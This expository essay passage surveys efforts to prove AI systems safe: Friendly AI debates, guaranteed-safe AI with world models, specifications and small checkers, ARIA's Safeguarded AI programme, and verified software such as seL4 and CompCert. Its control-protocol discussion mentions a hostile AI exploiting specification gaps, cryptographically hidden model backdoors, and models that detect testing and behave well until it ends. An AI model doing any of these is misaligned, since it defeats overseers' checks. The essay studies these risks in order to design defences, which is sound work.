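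His guess at the meaning of "provably" allowed any assumptions that seemed reasonable. But if someone assumes that an AI always knows what is good for people and always does it, the proof of friendliness takes one line. So "provably Friendly" has no definite meaning until someone lists the assumptions.

Vladimir Nesov had given a partial answer two years earlier, in the comments on Yudkowsky (2008), *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Nesov wanted a proof that the AI's algorithm does what its designers intended, given formal rules for running it and reliable hardware. He thought this part needed proof because the AI must not lose track of its target over a huge number of steps. But nobody had stated the whole problem mathematically, so he expected a solution to be "almost certainly correct" at best. He wrote that provability is about knowing what you are doing, "not about setting a standard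 that is too high".

This names some of the assumptions, but "what you intended" still needs a definition. Goertzel and Joel Pitt later argued that a proof of friendliness would require both new mathematics and a formal definition of friendliness. One of the 2008 commenters had called a formal definition "a reasonable minimum requirement" for taking Yudkowsky seriously. Yudkowsky referred readers to his essay on what people would want if they were better informed, a proposal Bill Hibbard had disputed.

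Wilson had tried to keep the two problems separate in 2005. He was sceptical of Yudkowsky's ideas about what a Friendly AI should want, but supported his work on verifying that an AI keeps whatever goals it has. The separation makes sense, and it means work on the proof needn't wait for a definition of friendliness. However, nobody could call the result a proof of friendliness without one.

### Whether a proof would come in time

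Even a perfect proof is of little use if another team has already built a dangerous AI. In *SIAI CV critique*, Hibbard (2005) found it hard to imagine the Singularity Institute finishing before Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense.

Legg developed the point in 2008, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In that post, Yudkowsky explains why he gave up trying to build an AI without first understanding how to make it safe. He compares going ahead to stepping on ground that might contain a landmine, where even an excellent argument for taking the risk won't stop the mine from going off. Legg understood Yudkowsky's plan as solving friendliness first and building the AI afterwards. He thought that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things, and that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful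 AI.

Yudkowsky replied that these aren't separate jobs, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". He added that being safer than your rivals doesn't help if you aren't safe enough. Legg answered that a small group was still trying to solve a harder version of the problem than everyone else, with fewer of the available methods. Most AI researchers he spoke to thought worrying about safety was nuts, so he would prefer "a machine that will only probably kill us" to one built by people who had never considered the issue. He wrote that provably safe designs "aren't going to matter much to us if we're already dead."

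Yudkowsky's remaining hope was that anyone clever enough to build such an AI would also see the danger and slow down. A later commenter doubted this, because clever people can be willing to risk other people's lives, or can work for institutions that push them to do so.

Another commenter asked when it becomes better to go ahead than to do more research on friendliness. Suppose each year of research adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the design is safe, starting from zero, and takes 10 points off the chance of finishing first, starting from 100. The chance of being both safe and first is then highest after five years, at 25 percent. It falls to zero after ten years, when the design is certain to be safe.

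Nesov would reject the first of these suppositions. He compared safety to a 150-bit secret key of which someone has found 100 bits. Finding 10 more at the last minute is useless, because there are still 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, possible keys. If safety is like this, a half-finished design has almost no chance of being safe, and going ahead after five years is nearly as bad as going ahead at once. But Nesov didn't insist on certainty. He would accept a design with a 1 percent chance of success if disaster were otherwise almost certain, as long as the designers really knew it had that chance.

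Legg has been right so far about the order of events. Companies have built very capable AI systems, and nobody has proved one friendly. But this doesn't show that a less ambitious plan for safety would have worked, which is what he and Nesov disagreed about.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, by Sotala and a co-author, compares a 10 percent chance of full safety with a 40 percent chance of 40 percent safety. They thought teams using imperfect methods would probably build a general AI before the Singularity Institute did, so some safety measures for such systems were better than none. The second plan has the higher expected safety, 0.16 to 0.10, but this depends on several assumptions.

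One assumption is that the 40 percent safety figure is right. The second plan is better only if its design is more than 25 percent safe, since 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Yudkowsky put the true figure near zero. He thought people who settle for a rough approach never examine the problem closely enough to find the flaws.

The calculation also counts every case in which a plan isn't achieved as a disaster, but another team's AI might turn out well by luck. If the chance of this is q, the totals become 0.10 + 0.90q for the first plan and 0.16 + 0.60q for the second. The totals are equal when q is 20 percent, and the first plan is better when q is higher.

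| Assumption | Aim for full safety | Aim for 40 percent safety |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| The "40 percent" design is really 5 percent safe | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Other teams' AIs turn out well 30 percent of the time | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The first column also overstates how much safety a proof would provide. Sotala and the co-author doubted that 100 percent safety is possible, since the proof might be wrong and the real system would involve compromises that the theory didn't cover. They therefore wanted the same fallback measures even for a design proved Friendly.

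The two writers suggested working on both plans in parallel. If the plans succeed or fail independently, and people use the imperfect design only when the proof isn't ready, the chance of a good outcome is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.16, or about 24 percent. That is better than either plan alone, provided that splitting money and researchers between them doesn't lower the chances of both.

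## Guaranteed safe AI: proof relative to a model of the world

Goertzel complained that "provably Friendly" had no definite meaning until someone listed the assumptions. The modern proposals start with that list. Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier establishes from a world model and a safety specification. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. At the Bletchley Summit, the British government's 2023 meeting on AI safety, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple had discovered how similar their research plans were.

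The world model predicts the AI's effects, and the specification says which of them are acceptable. A typical guarantee looks like this:

> Under model M, the probability of a forbidden outcome within time T is at most ε.

In symbols, this is P_M(forbidden outcome by time T) ≤ ε. In 2006 Yudkowsky hoped for an AI whose goals would stay stable through any number of rewrites. The newer claim is about what happens in a stated model while the AI does a particular job, and it allows a small chance of failure.

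### How to prove that a probability is small

The proof about the water tank gave certainty within its model, which is the case ε = 0. Such certainty is rarely possible when there are random disturbances, but it may still be possible to prove a bound.

Suppose a drone hovers 20 metres from a wall. Each second, the wind blows it one metre closer with probability at most 1/3, and otherwise the controller moves it one metre farther away. The drone's danger score is (1/2)^d, where d is its distance from the wall in metres. The score is 1 at the wall and about one in a million at 20 metres.

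Moving a metre closer doubles the score, and moving a metre away halves it. When the wind is at its worst, the average score one second later is therefore

> 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

times the present score. So the score never rises on average. It is also never negative, and it equals 1 if the drone hits the wall, so the chance of ever hitting the wall is at most the starting score of about one in a million. This is the martingale argument about self-modification again, with a high score now meaning danger instead of safety.

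Mathematicians call a score like this a *supermartingale*. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, includes supermartingales among the certificates that a verifier could check. Writing one by hand may be hopeless for a complicated system, but an AI could search for one.

The time limit T matters if the score can rise over time. Suppose rare gusts raise it by an average of up to one billionth per second. The chance of a crash within T seconds is then at most the starting score plus T billionths. This bound is under five in a million for an hour, but about 3 percent for a year.

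Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Shorter periods make the proofs easier, but they don't reduce the total risk by themselves. If the drone starts every hour at 20 metres, the hourly bounds add up to about 4 percent over a year. The main advantage is that people can correct the model between periods.

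If the wind actually blows the drone closer to the wall half the time, the drone is certain to hit it eventually, even though the certificate is still valid for the original model.

Engineers can allow for this by using several models. Suppose they are 99 percent sure that the tank's valve shuts within 3 seconds. They think there is a 1 percent chance that it takes 5, in which case the tank would have a 20 percent chance of overflowing within a year. The overall chance of an overflow is then 0.2 percent. If they have no good basis for the 1 percent figure, they face what economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, and the cautious choice is to use the worst model, which gives 20 percent. They could also lower the threshold to 88 litres, which prevents an overflow in both models.

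A model doesn't have to predict everything. The tank model assumes only that people may draw off water at any time or not at all, and the proof covers every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating human behaviour this way in general, because it may not be feasible to build an accurate and understandable model of a person. But if the model allows people to do almost anything, the verifier may have to reject almost every plan.

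There is also a chance, δ, that none of the models is right. The chance of failure is then at most ε + δ. If δ is 1 percent, lowering ε from one in a thousand to one in a million only reduces this bound from 1.1 percent to just over 1 percent. Critics doubt that δ can be small for an AI that acts in society at large.

### An untrusted AI and a small checker

Under this approach, people don't have to trust the AI that makes the plans. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers build it, and it can be a neural network that nobody understands. The arrangement works roughly as follows:

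1. People write the world model and the specification, perhaps with help from AI tools, and audit them.
2. The AI receives a task. It returns a plan, or a program for controlling some equipment, together with a certificate.
3. A checker goes through the certificate. If any step is invalid, the plan goes no further.
4. If the certificate is valid, the plan goes ahead. A monitor compares events with the world model, and a simpler backup controller takes over if they stop matching.

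The backup is necessary because switching a system off can be dangerous in itself, as with the controller of a moving car.

The checker can be short enough for a programmer to read in an afternoon. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for the proof language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python.

The rule that closes the tank's valve at 92 litres, whatever the AI chooses, is a simple version of the same idea, and so is the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues computed.

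The arrangement avoids part of the problem that worried Yudkowsky and Wilson. Even if the AI rewrites itself many times between tasks and its goals change completely, its next plan still has to pass the same checker. Risk can add up over many plans, but people know the bound on each plan's risk in advance and can limit the number of plans.

A hostile AI could still look for a plan that satisfies the specification but causes harm the specification doesn't mention. The more capable the AI, the better it will be at this. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a specification may need to be highly accurate if a strong planner is working against it. Whether anyone can specify harm that accurately is disputed.

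So the trusted base still includes much more than the checker. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs. She adds that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to think it is about the system they are using.

Guaranteed safe AI suits some tasks much better than others. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a system that screens DNA orders and rejects sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. Its decision is simple, although its world model has to relate molecules to disease. It is harder to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and in what circumstances. Safety may be easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can state formally that a car must not hit a pedestrian, but nobody has a complete formal definition of what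 a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

A certificate could also help people who don't trust one another. Rival companies or governments could each check it with their own software, as long as they agreed on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which countries have been more willing to ratify when they could verify that the others were complying.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's larger plan

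Tegmark and Omohundro want to go further and prove properties of the AI itself. They propose that every powerful AI in use should consist of *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. An AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker, and people keep control of the specification. George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in the 1990s for much simpler properties.

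Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of this software will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. In their view, neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and this power doesn't depend on their being hard to understand. Once a network has learned a task, an AI could convert what the network has learned into ordinary code. The network might output a description of its own method, or another AI might work out the method by studying the network's internal parts, which is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

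They think the converted code need not perform any worse, and might even be more efficient. Their evidence is that older methods beat neural networks at some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known data points when there are only a few variables. Such tasks are much simpler than writing an essay or diagnosing a disease, so this only weakly supports the claim that all of a large network's abilities can be converted into readable code.

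The other half of their plan is hardware that runs code only if it comes with a suitable proof. They use the term *provable contract* for a secure device that checks whether an action meets a formal specification before allowing it. They describe a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and releases the virus from drones. Under their plan, the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, and a block at any one of them would stop the attack.

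This would take a global standard and a lot of new equipment. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. They compare the result to drug regulation, where a company must show a product is safe before selling it, except that the hardware would enforce the rule automatically.

They also suggest easier goals, such as proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. As an example of poor security, they say that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. This also illustrates a specification error. A proof that the missiles could not launch without the correct code would have been valid, but it would have given little assurance against an unauthorised launch because the code was so easy to guess.

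Their argument that proof is the *only* path uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. A computer has finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful hostile AI may find.

For a fully described machine with finitely many states, the conclusion is right in principle. Either some run breaks the rule, or checking every case proves that none does. But the check might take longer than the age of the universe, so a machine could be safe without anyone ever finding the proof. The argument therefore shows that a machine is dangerous if no proof exists, not that it is dangerous if nobody has found one. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without an explicit proof. They reply that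 people would then have to rely on evidence, which a clever adversary can fake. That is a strong reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that every other approach will fail.

### From weak guarantees to strong ones

Dalrymple and colleagues accept less than a complete proof in some cases. They grade the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if people managed to build it. The grades don't measure how likely anyone is to succeed, and the same grade doesn't mean the same strength for different components.

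| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | Human judges follow their intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A trained system that generates causal models, which people test against known science | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
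| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some concepts | An automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | A search that also examines the system's internal states |
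| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | A search of this kind that starts where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same search, with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

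The weakest and strongest options for the world model both involve having none. At Level 0, nobody has written down the assumptions about the world, while at Level 5 the claim needs none because it would be true whatever the world was like.

Level 4 is extremely ambitious. A proof from the laws of physics would take an immense amount of computation, and physics alone wouldn't be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells, which people have to learn by observation. One possible compromise is to use strict models for sensors and motors and looser ones for people.

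On the scale for specifications, the tank's water-level rule is at Level 3, as are most of the other routine examples. Level 7 would be a complete statement of human values, which nobody is close to writing. A specification can also use a cautious substitute for harm, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world, but this could rule out much useful behaviour.

Only Levels 8 to 10 of the verifier provide the strong guarantees that Dalrymple and colleagues want. They consider Level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, because people can read the checker's code instead of the proof. Much of the testing that companies do on AI systems is at the lower levels, which give a list of the failures testers found but no upper bound on how many they missed.

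### Why testing, interpretability and training may not be enough

Testing is least reliable when someone is trying to defeat it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a developer could hide a backdoor in a model that makes it misbehave only when given a secret input. Cryptographic methods can make such a backdoor extremely hard to find for anyone who doesn't know the input. A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

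Better analysis can strengthen the evidence. If two detectors each miss a pedestrian once in a thousand times, and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same pedestrian only once in a million times. But fog may affect both detectors at once, so somebody has to justify the assumption of independence. The assumptions in a world model need the same kind of justification, but this one is easier to overlook.

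Interpretability might provide a guarantee if researchers could extract a network's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, and prove that the policy was safe. Dalrymple and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but suspect that a policy will often be more complicated than a model of the world it acts in. A program that plays chess well is much harder to describe than the rules of chess, which fit on a page. Which of the two is more complicated is, in their view, an empirical question, and the answer may differ between areas. A model of the economy, for instance, could be more complicated than a simple rule for trading in it.

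Training, too, can make failures rare without ruling them out. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result that if training makes a bad behaviour less common without removing it, some prompt can still bring it out. It can also be unclear what goals the system has learned. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data about people's choices usually fits more than one set of preferences.

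They compare AI with bridge-building. About 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell to less than 0.4 percent per decade with better engineering theory. This is a good argument for explicit models and numerical safety targets, but a weaker one for formal proof, because engineers achieved most of the improvement without machine-checked proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a range of methods, starting with the cheap tests available now and adding stronger guarantees as they become possible. The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities published in 2025 by an international group of AI safety researchers, also includes formal verification as one method among many. It places verification within research on developing trustworthy systems, and has separate programmes for assessing risks and for controlling AI systems in use.

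### ARIA's attempt to build it

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Ammann later replaced him. According to Ammann, the original plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" of the kind described above.

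The programme began with theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a search for a common language in which people, and later AI systems, could write world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA funded 22 theory projects and later listed 15 as active and 7 as closed. One of them, at the University of Birmingham, develops supermartingale certificates like the drone's danger score. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* announced a further call in 2025 that offered £14.2 million for software. ARIA also funded six teams to study how specifications could reflect the values of the people they affect.

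ARIA had set aside another £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, but cancelled this part of the programme in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the required abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants.

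The applications also changed. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses. ARIA suggested areas including energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA says the team is now working with companies to build and test AI systems, but gives no figures for the systems' safety.

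ARIA let these projects finish but dropped the planned second phase, which would have funded more work on physical systems. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to provide access to AI than a general chat service. The plan depended on the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, which ARIA concluded was false.

A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems that go through it, so it does little good if someone else can run an equally powerful AI without one. Legg made a similar objection to Friendly AI in 2008. Tegmark and Omohundro's secure hardware is meant to prevent this, but it would require the kind of international agreement that ARIA now considers less likely. Ammann says the programme has turned to making society more resilient instead.

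In practice, this mostly means secure software. AI can now find security flaws faster than people can repair them, so Ammann wants to use AI to prove that whole classes of flaws are absent, a new approach she describes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and after each one an independent group tries to break their work. By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight of these projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A later call, with an October deadline, offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect.

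There is good evidence that the method can work for software. Between 2012 and 2017, the HACMS programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, produced verified flight-control software for several vehicles, including a helicopter that carried people. Expert attackers could not break the software. The main obstacle has been the labour required, since the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI is changing this quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

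These results support the part of the proposal about proofs and checkers. They provide less evidence about world models, because a model for a software library mostly has to describe the processor, the possible inputs and what an attacker can do, while a model for a power grid or a clinical trial has to include weather, equipment or patients. Ammann still hopes to reach such systems as the tools improve, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

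Ammann also leaves open how much the plan's methods can rely on AI. The plan assumes that AI agents can do much of the work without people having to trust them blindly, but she writes that how much the agents can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. This matters most when agents help write the specification or the world model, because the checker can't catch their mistakes there.

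## The case for proving components and testing the rest

ARIA's turn towards secure software fits the more modest view that engineers should prove the parts of a system they can define exactly, and rely on tests, monitoring and backups for everything else. Proof then removes whole classes of error from those parts, but it doesn't make the whole system safe.

Luke Muehlhauser set out much of this view in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). He starts with cryptography, where people had been calling systems "provably secure" for decades. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could efficiently break his encryption system could also efficiently factor very large numbers, so the system's security depended on the assumption that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily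 by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice. Rabin's definition of security didn't cover this kind of attack. In 2007 another group published a signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later other researchers easily broke the scheme because the proof contained an error.

Muehlhauser expects the same problems with Friendly AI. Nobody can be certain that a specification of friendliness is complete or that a long proof has no mistakes, and he thinks friendliness is harder to specify than security because it involves so much philosophy. He still wants proofs. "If we prove it correct, it might work," he writes, and he is sure that an unproved design won't. His examples support the first claim much better than the second. He doesn't insist on verifying an entire AI, and suggests that people might prove things only about the top layer, which controls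 the rest.

Wei Dai, a programmer who had published an attack on the SSH2 security protocol, similarly worried that people would prove an AI design safe and then discover that the proof or its definition of safety was wrong, as still happened often in cryptography after decades of work. Asked whether proofs that an algorithm is correct fail as often, Dai guessed that they fail less, because an algorithm is easier to test and its intended behavior is easier to define. He thought friendliness was even harder to test and define than security in cryptography.

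If Dai is right, ordinary software is a favourable case for proof, and its record shows how well the method works in good conditions.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the rest of the computer, so a single bug in it can do almost unlimited damage. seL4 is a very small kernel. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when its developers first verified it. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group that developed it, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C. The proof was 200,000 lines long.

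Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the method, which they call *refinement*. The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification, a detailed design and the C code. They then proved that each level does only what the level above it allows:

> behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours of the design ⊆ behaviours of the specification

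The symbol ⊆ means "are all among", so if no behaviour in the specification lets one program overwrite another's data without permission, no behaviour of the C code does either. People can therefore prove properties like this about the specification, which is much simpler than the code. Later work extended the proof to the machine code, so it no longer assumes that the compiler is correct.

The hardest part was finding invariants, as in the water tank proof. The tank needed one, while the kernel needed more than 150.

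The seL4 project took roughly 27 person-years. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2, proving it correct took 20.5 (including 9 for general tools), and the security proofs took the other 4.1. Klein and colleagues estimate that a team could now build and verify a similar kernel in 8 person-years, about twice the effort of ordinary software of that size.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team started its proof. The proof revealed 144 more. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one case, the hardware used 0xFF to report that no interrupt was waiting, but a line of code checked for zero. The first 16 defects were found through ordinary use rather than a thorough search, so careful testing would probably have found some of the 144.

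The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a defect in the verified code since 2009, in tests or in use. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and code that relied on assumptions about the hardware or the compiler.

This is the project's own account, and "defect" here means a departure from the specification. Klein and colleagues mention the cynic's view that such a proof only shows that the code has no more bugs than the specification. They answer this by proving more properties of the specification, as they did for security. But Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody had yet proved that the specification does what programmers would expect from reading the kernel's manual. He and his colleagues have nearly finished such proofs for a few operations.

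The assumptions also limit how people can use the kernel. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty one could overwrite the kernel even if the kernel's code is correct. The seL4 proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly, so anyone who installs one has to verify its driver as well.

### The CompCert compiler

CompCert compiles C code into machine code and comes with a proof that the machine code does the same thing as the C code. In 2011 Yang and colleagues published tests of CompCert and ten other C compilers. They generated C programs at random, compiled each one with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug. They reported 325 bugs and found some in every compiler.

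Six of CompCert's bugs were in its *front end*, the unverified part that reads the C code. One test program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that was always 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program evaluated it as false. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions that the processor couldn't represent, though the next program in the chain caught them.

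Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle part of compilers, which makes programs faster, in every compiler they tested except CompCert, where that part is verified. By early 2011, they had used about six years of processor time trying to make the newest version of CompCert produce wrong code, and had not succeeded.

A failure to find bugs is, by itself, weak evidence that a program is correct. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that the same test generator also seemed to run out of bugs to find in two ordinary compilers, GCC and LLVM, and that other methods then found many more. For CompCert, however, the test results agree with a proof about the same code. CompCert's main developer responded to the bug reports by extending the proof to more of the front end.

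### Verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers have to keep copies of the same data consistent even if some computers crash or messages go missing. The *protocols*, or rules for doing this, are notoriously hard to get right. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16.

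| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 0 | |
| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a system to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, a build tool reported that the program had passed |

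Many of the bugs in the linking code came from false assumptions. For example, Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. The linking code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically totaled a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the trusted base.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the program so that it no longer detected repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider the gap a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they were proving.

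Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found that 12 of the 555 bugs in their sample, about 2 percent, were protocol bugs. They warn against comparing bug totals with those of the verified systems, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Around 70 percent of the 555 bugs were in data storage and management tools, and the three research systems had no verified equivalent for many of these features. A perfect proof of the protocol would therefore have prevented few of the reported bugs, although some of those might have been very hard to find in other ways. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites a bug in the database DynamoDB that got past extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing.

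In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with other methods given the same resources. Klein and colleagues partly answer this by putting the cost of seL4 and its correctness proof at $362 per line, against an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for software certified to a high level without such a proof. Their figures describe their own project and compare costs, not reliability. The evidence here includes no controlled comparison of the kind Jones wanted.

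### Side channels

MIRI's essay also warns about *side channels*, which leak information through a computer's physical behaviour, such as the power it uses. Spectre, an attack made public in 2018, uses timing as its side channel. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts on it early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its *cache*, a small, fast memory. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes the processor fetch data from a location that depends on a secret. The attacker then works out the secret by measuring which locations have become quick to read.

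A proof of confidentiality shows that someone watching the system would see the same thing whatever the secret is. If p is the public input, and s and s′ are any two secrets, then

> Obs(p, s) = Obs(p, s′)

where Obs is everything that an observer in the model can see. Suppose a program prints "done" after one second if a secret bit is 0, and after two seconds if it is 1. If Obs contains only the printed text, the equation is true and a verifier will accept a proof of it. If Obs also contains the time, the equation is false.

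seL4's developers knew that their proof of confidentiality left out timing. Slides from NICTA (2013), the research centre where they worked, state that the theorem "doesn't cover timing channels". Spectre became public more than four years later. The proof also assumes that its hardware model includes every channel, and the seL4 project says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case."

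Researchers have since tried to include time in the models. CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) recommends attaching a time to every action an observer can see, and proving properties of hardware and software together. Sison describes how this could work for seL4. Each program gets its own part of the larger caches. When the kernel switches programs, it clears whatever they have to share and waits until a fixed moment, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing. The x86 and Arm processors that earlier researchers tested lacked some of the necessary instructions. Sison's group and its partners now have an experimental processor that includes them, and they are extending the seL4 proofs to match.

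*Granite* (2026) proves that a processor design, including its speculative execution, leaks no more information than a written contract allows. People still have to trust the contract, which is about 700 lines long, and a model of the memory. A proof about timing also leaves out power use and radiation, and covering those would require widening Obs again.

### Recent bugs in verified programs

AI agents now write a lot of verified software, and its bugs are in similar places. Both bugs in the compression program lean-zip, for example, were outside the proved code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with proof tools. Every proof succeeded, but the software still contained defects. In FrodoKEM, an encryption method, one function always packed two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest version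 of the method but wrong for the larger ones. The error was in the specification, and no one found it until someone ran tests with known answers for the larger versions.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports on agents that built verified programs for checking other programs' answers. Reviewers found defects in the specifications and in the published standards behind them. They also found a false proof, which arose where two trusted components read the same text.

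Some specification errors are mistakes about the design as a whole. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that if designers trust the wrong component, a proof will confirm that the software follows their faulty design. It also describes a temptation to weaken a specification when a proof fails shortly before a release, and recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code.

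Two systems called "verified" may also rest on very different assumptions, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of tools for checking a kind of cryptographic software. One project it describes, OpenVM, assumes that the argument tying its parts together is correct.

According to the newsletter Computer Things, bugs in the theorem prover itself are much rarer than every other way that verified code goes wrong. The cases above fit this, and suggest that machine checking has largely dealt with Dai's worry about wrong proofs, but not his worry about wrong definitions of safety. They also suggest that proof works very well on what it covers. Across seL4, CompCert and the three distributed systems, nearly all the known bugs were in code, models or specifications that people had trusted without proof. One exception was a verified function in Verdi that could run out of memory, which the proof did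 not account for.

### Combining proofs with tests in a safety case

Engineers need a way to combine a proof with evidence about everything the proof doesn't cover. In industries such as rail and nuclear power, they often write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step.

For the water tank, the main claim might be that the chance of water reaching the floor in any year is below one in 10,000. The safety case could support it as follows:

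1. The proof shows that the tank can't overflow if the valve shuts within 3 seconds, the sensor is accurate and the controller never misses a reading.
2. The manufacturer has records of 3,000 valves that each worked for a year without a slow closure. By the 3/N rule, the chance of a slow closure is probably below one in 1,000 a year. Suppose there is equally good evidence for the sensor and the controller. The chance that any of the three fails is then at most three in 1,000.
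3. An overflow pipe carries extra water to a drain, and tests suggest that it fails to do so one time in 100. If its failures are independent of the others, the chance of a wet floor is at most three in 100,000.
4. Limescale could slow the valve and block the pipe at the same time, so the engineers also have to explain why the failures are independent, perhaps because someone cleans the pipe every year.

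With the proof, people can answer three simpler questions by measurement instead of the hard question of whether any pattern of water use could make the controller overflow the tank. If the engineers have missed a fourth way the system could fail, the calculation underestimates the risk.

The seL4 developers also combine proof and testing. They run hundreds of tests for every change to the code, many of them on parts that the proof assumes are correct, such as the handling of caches. They also test verified code to check whether the specification matches what they intended.

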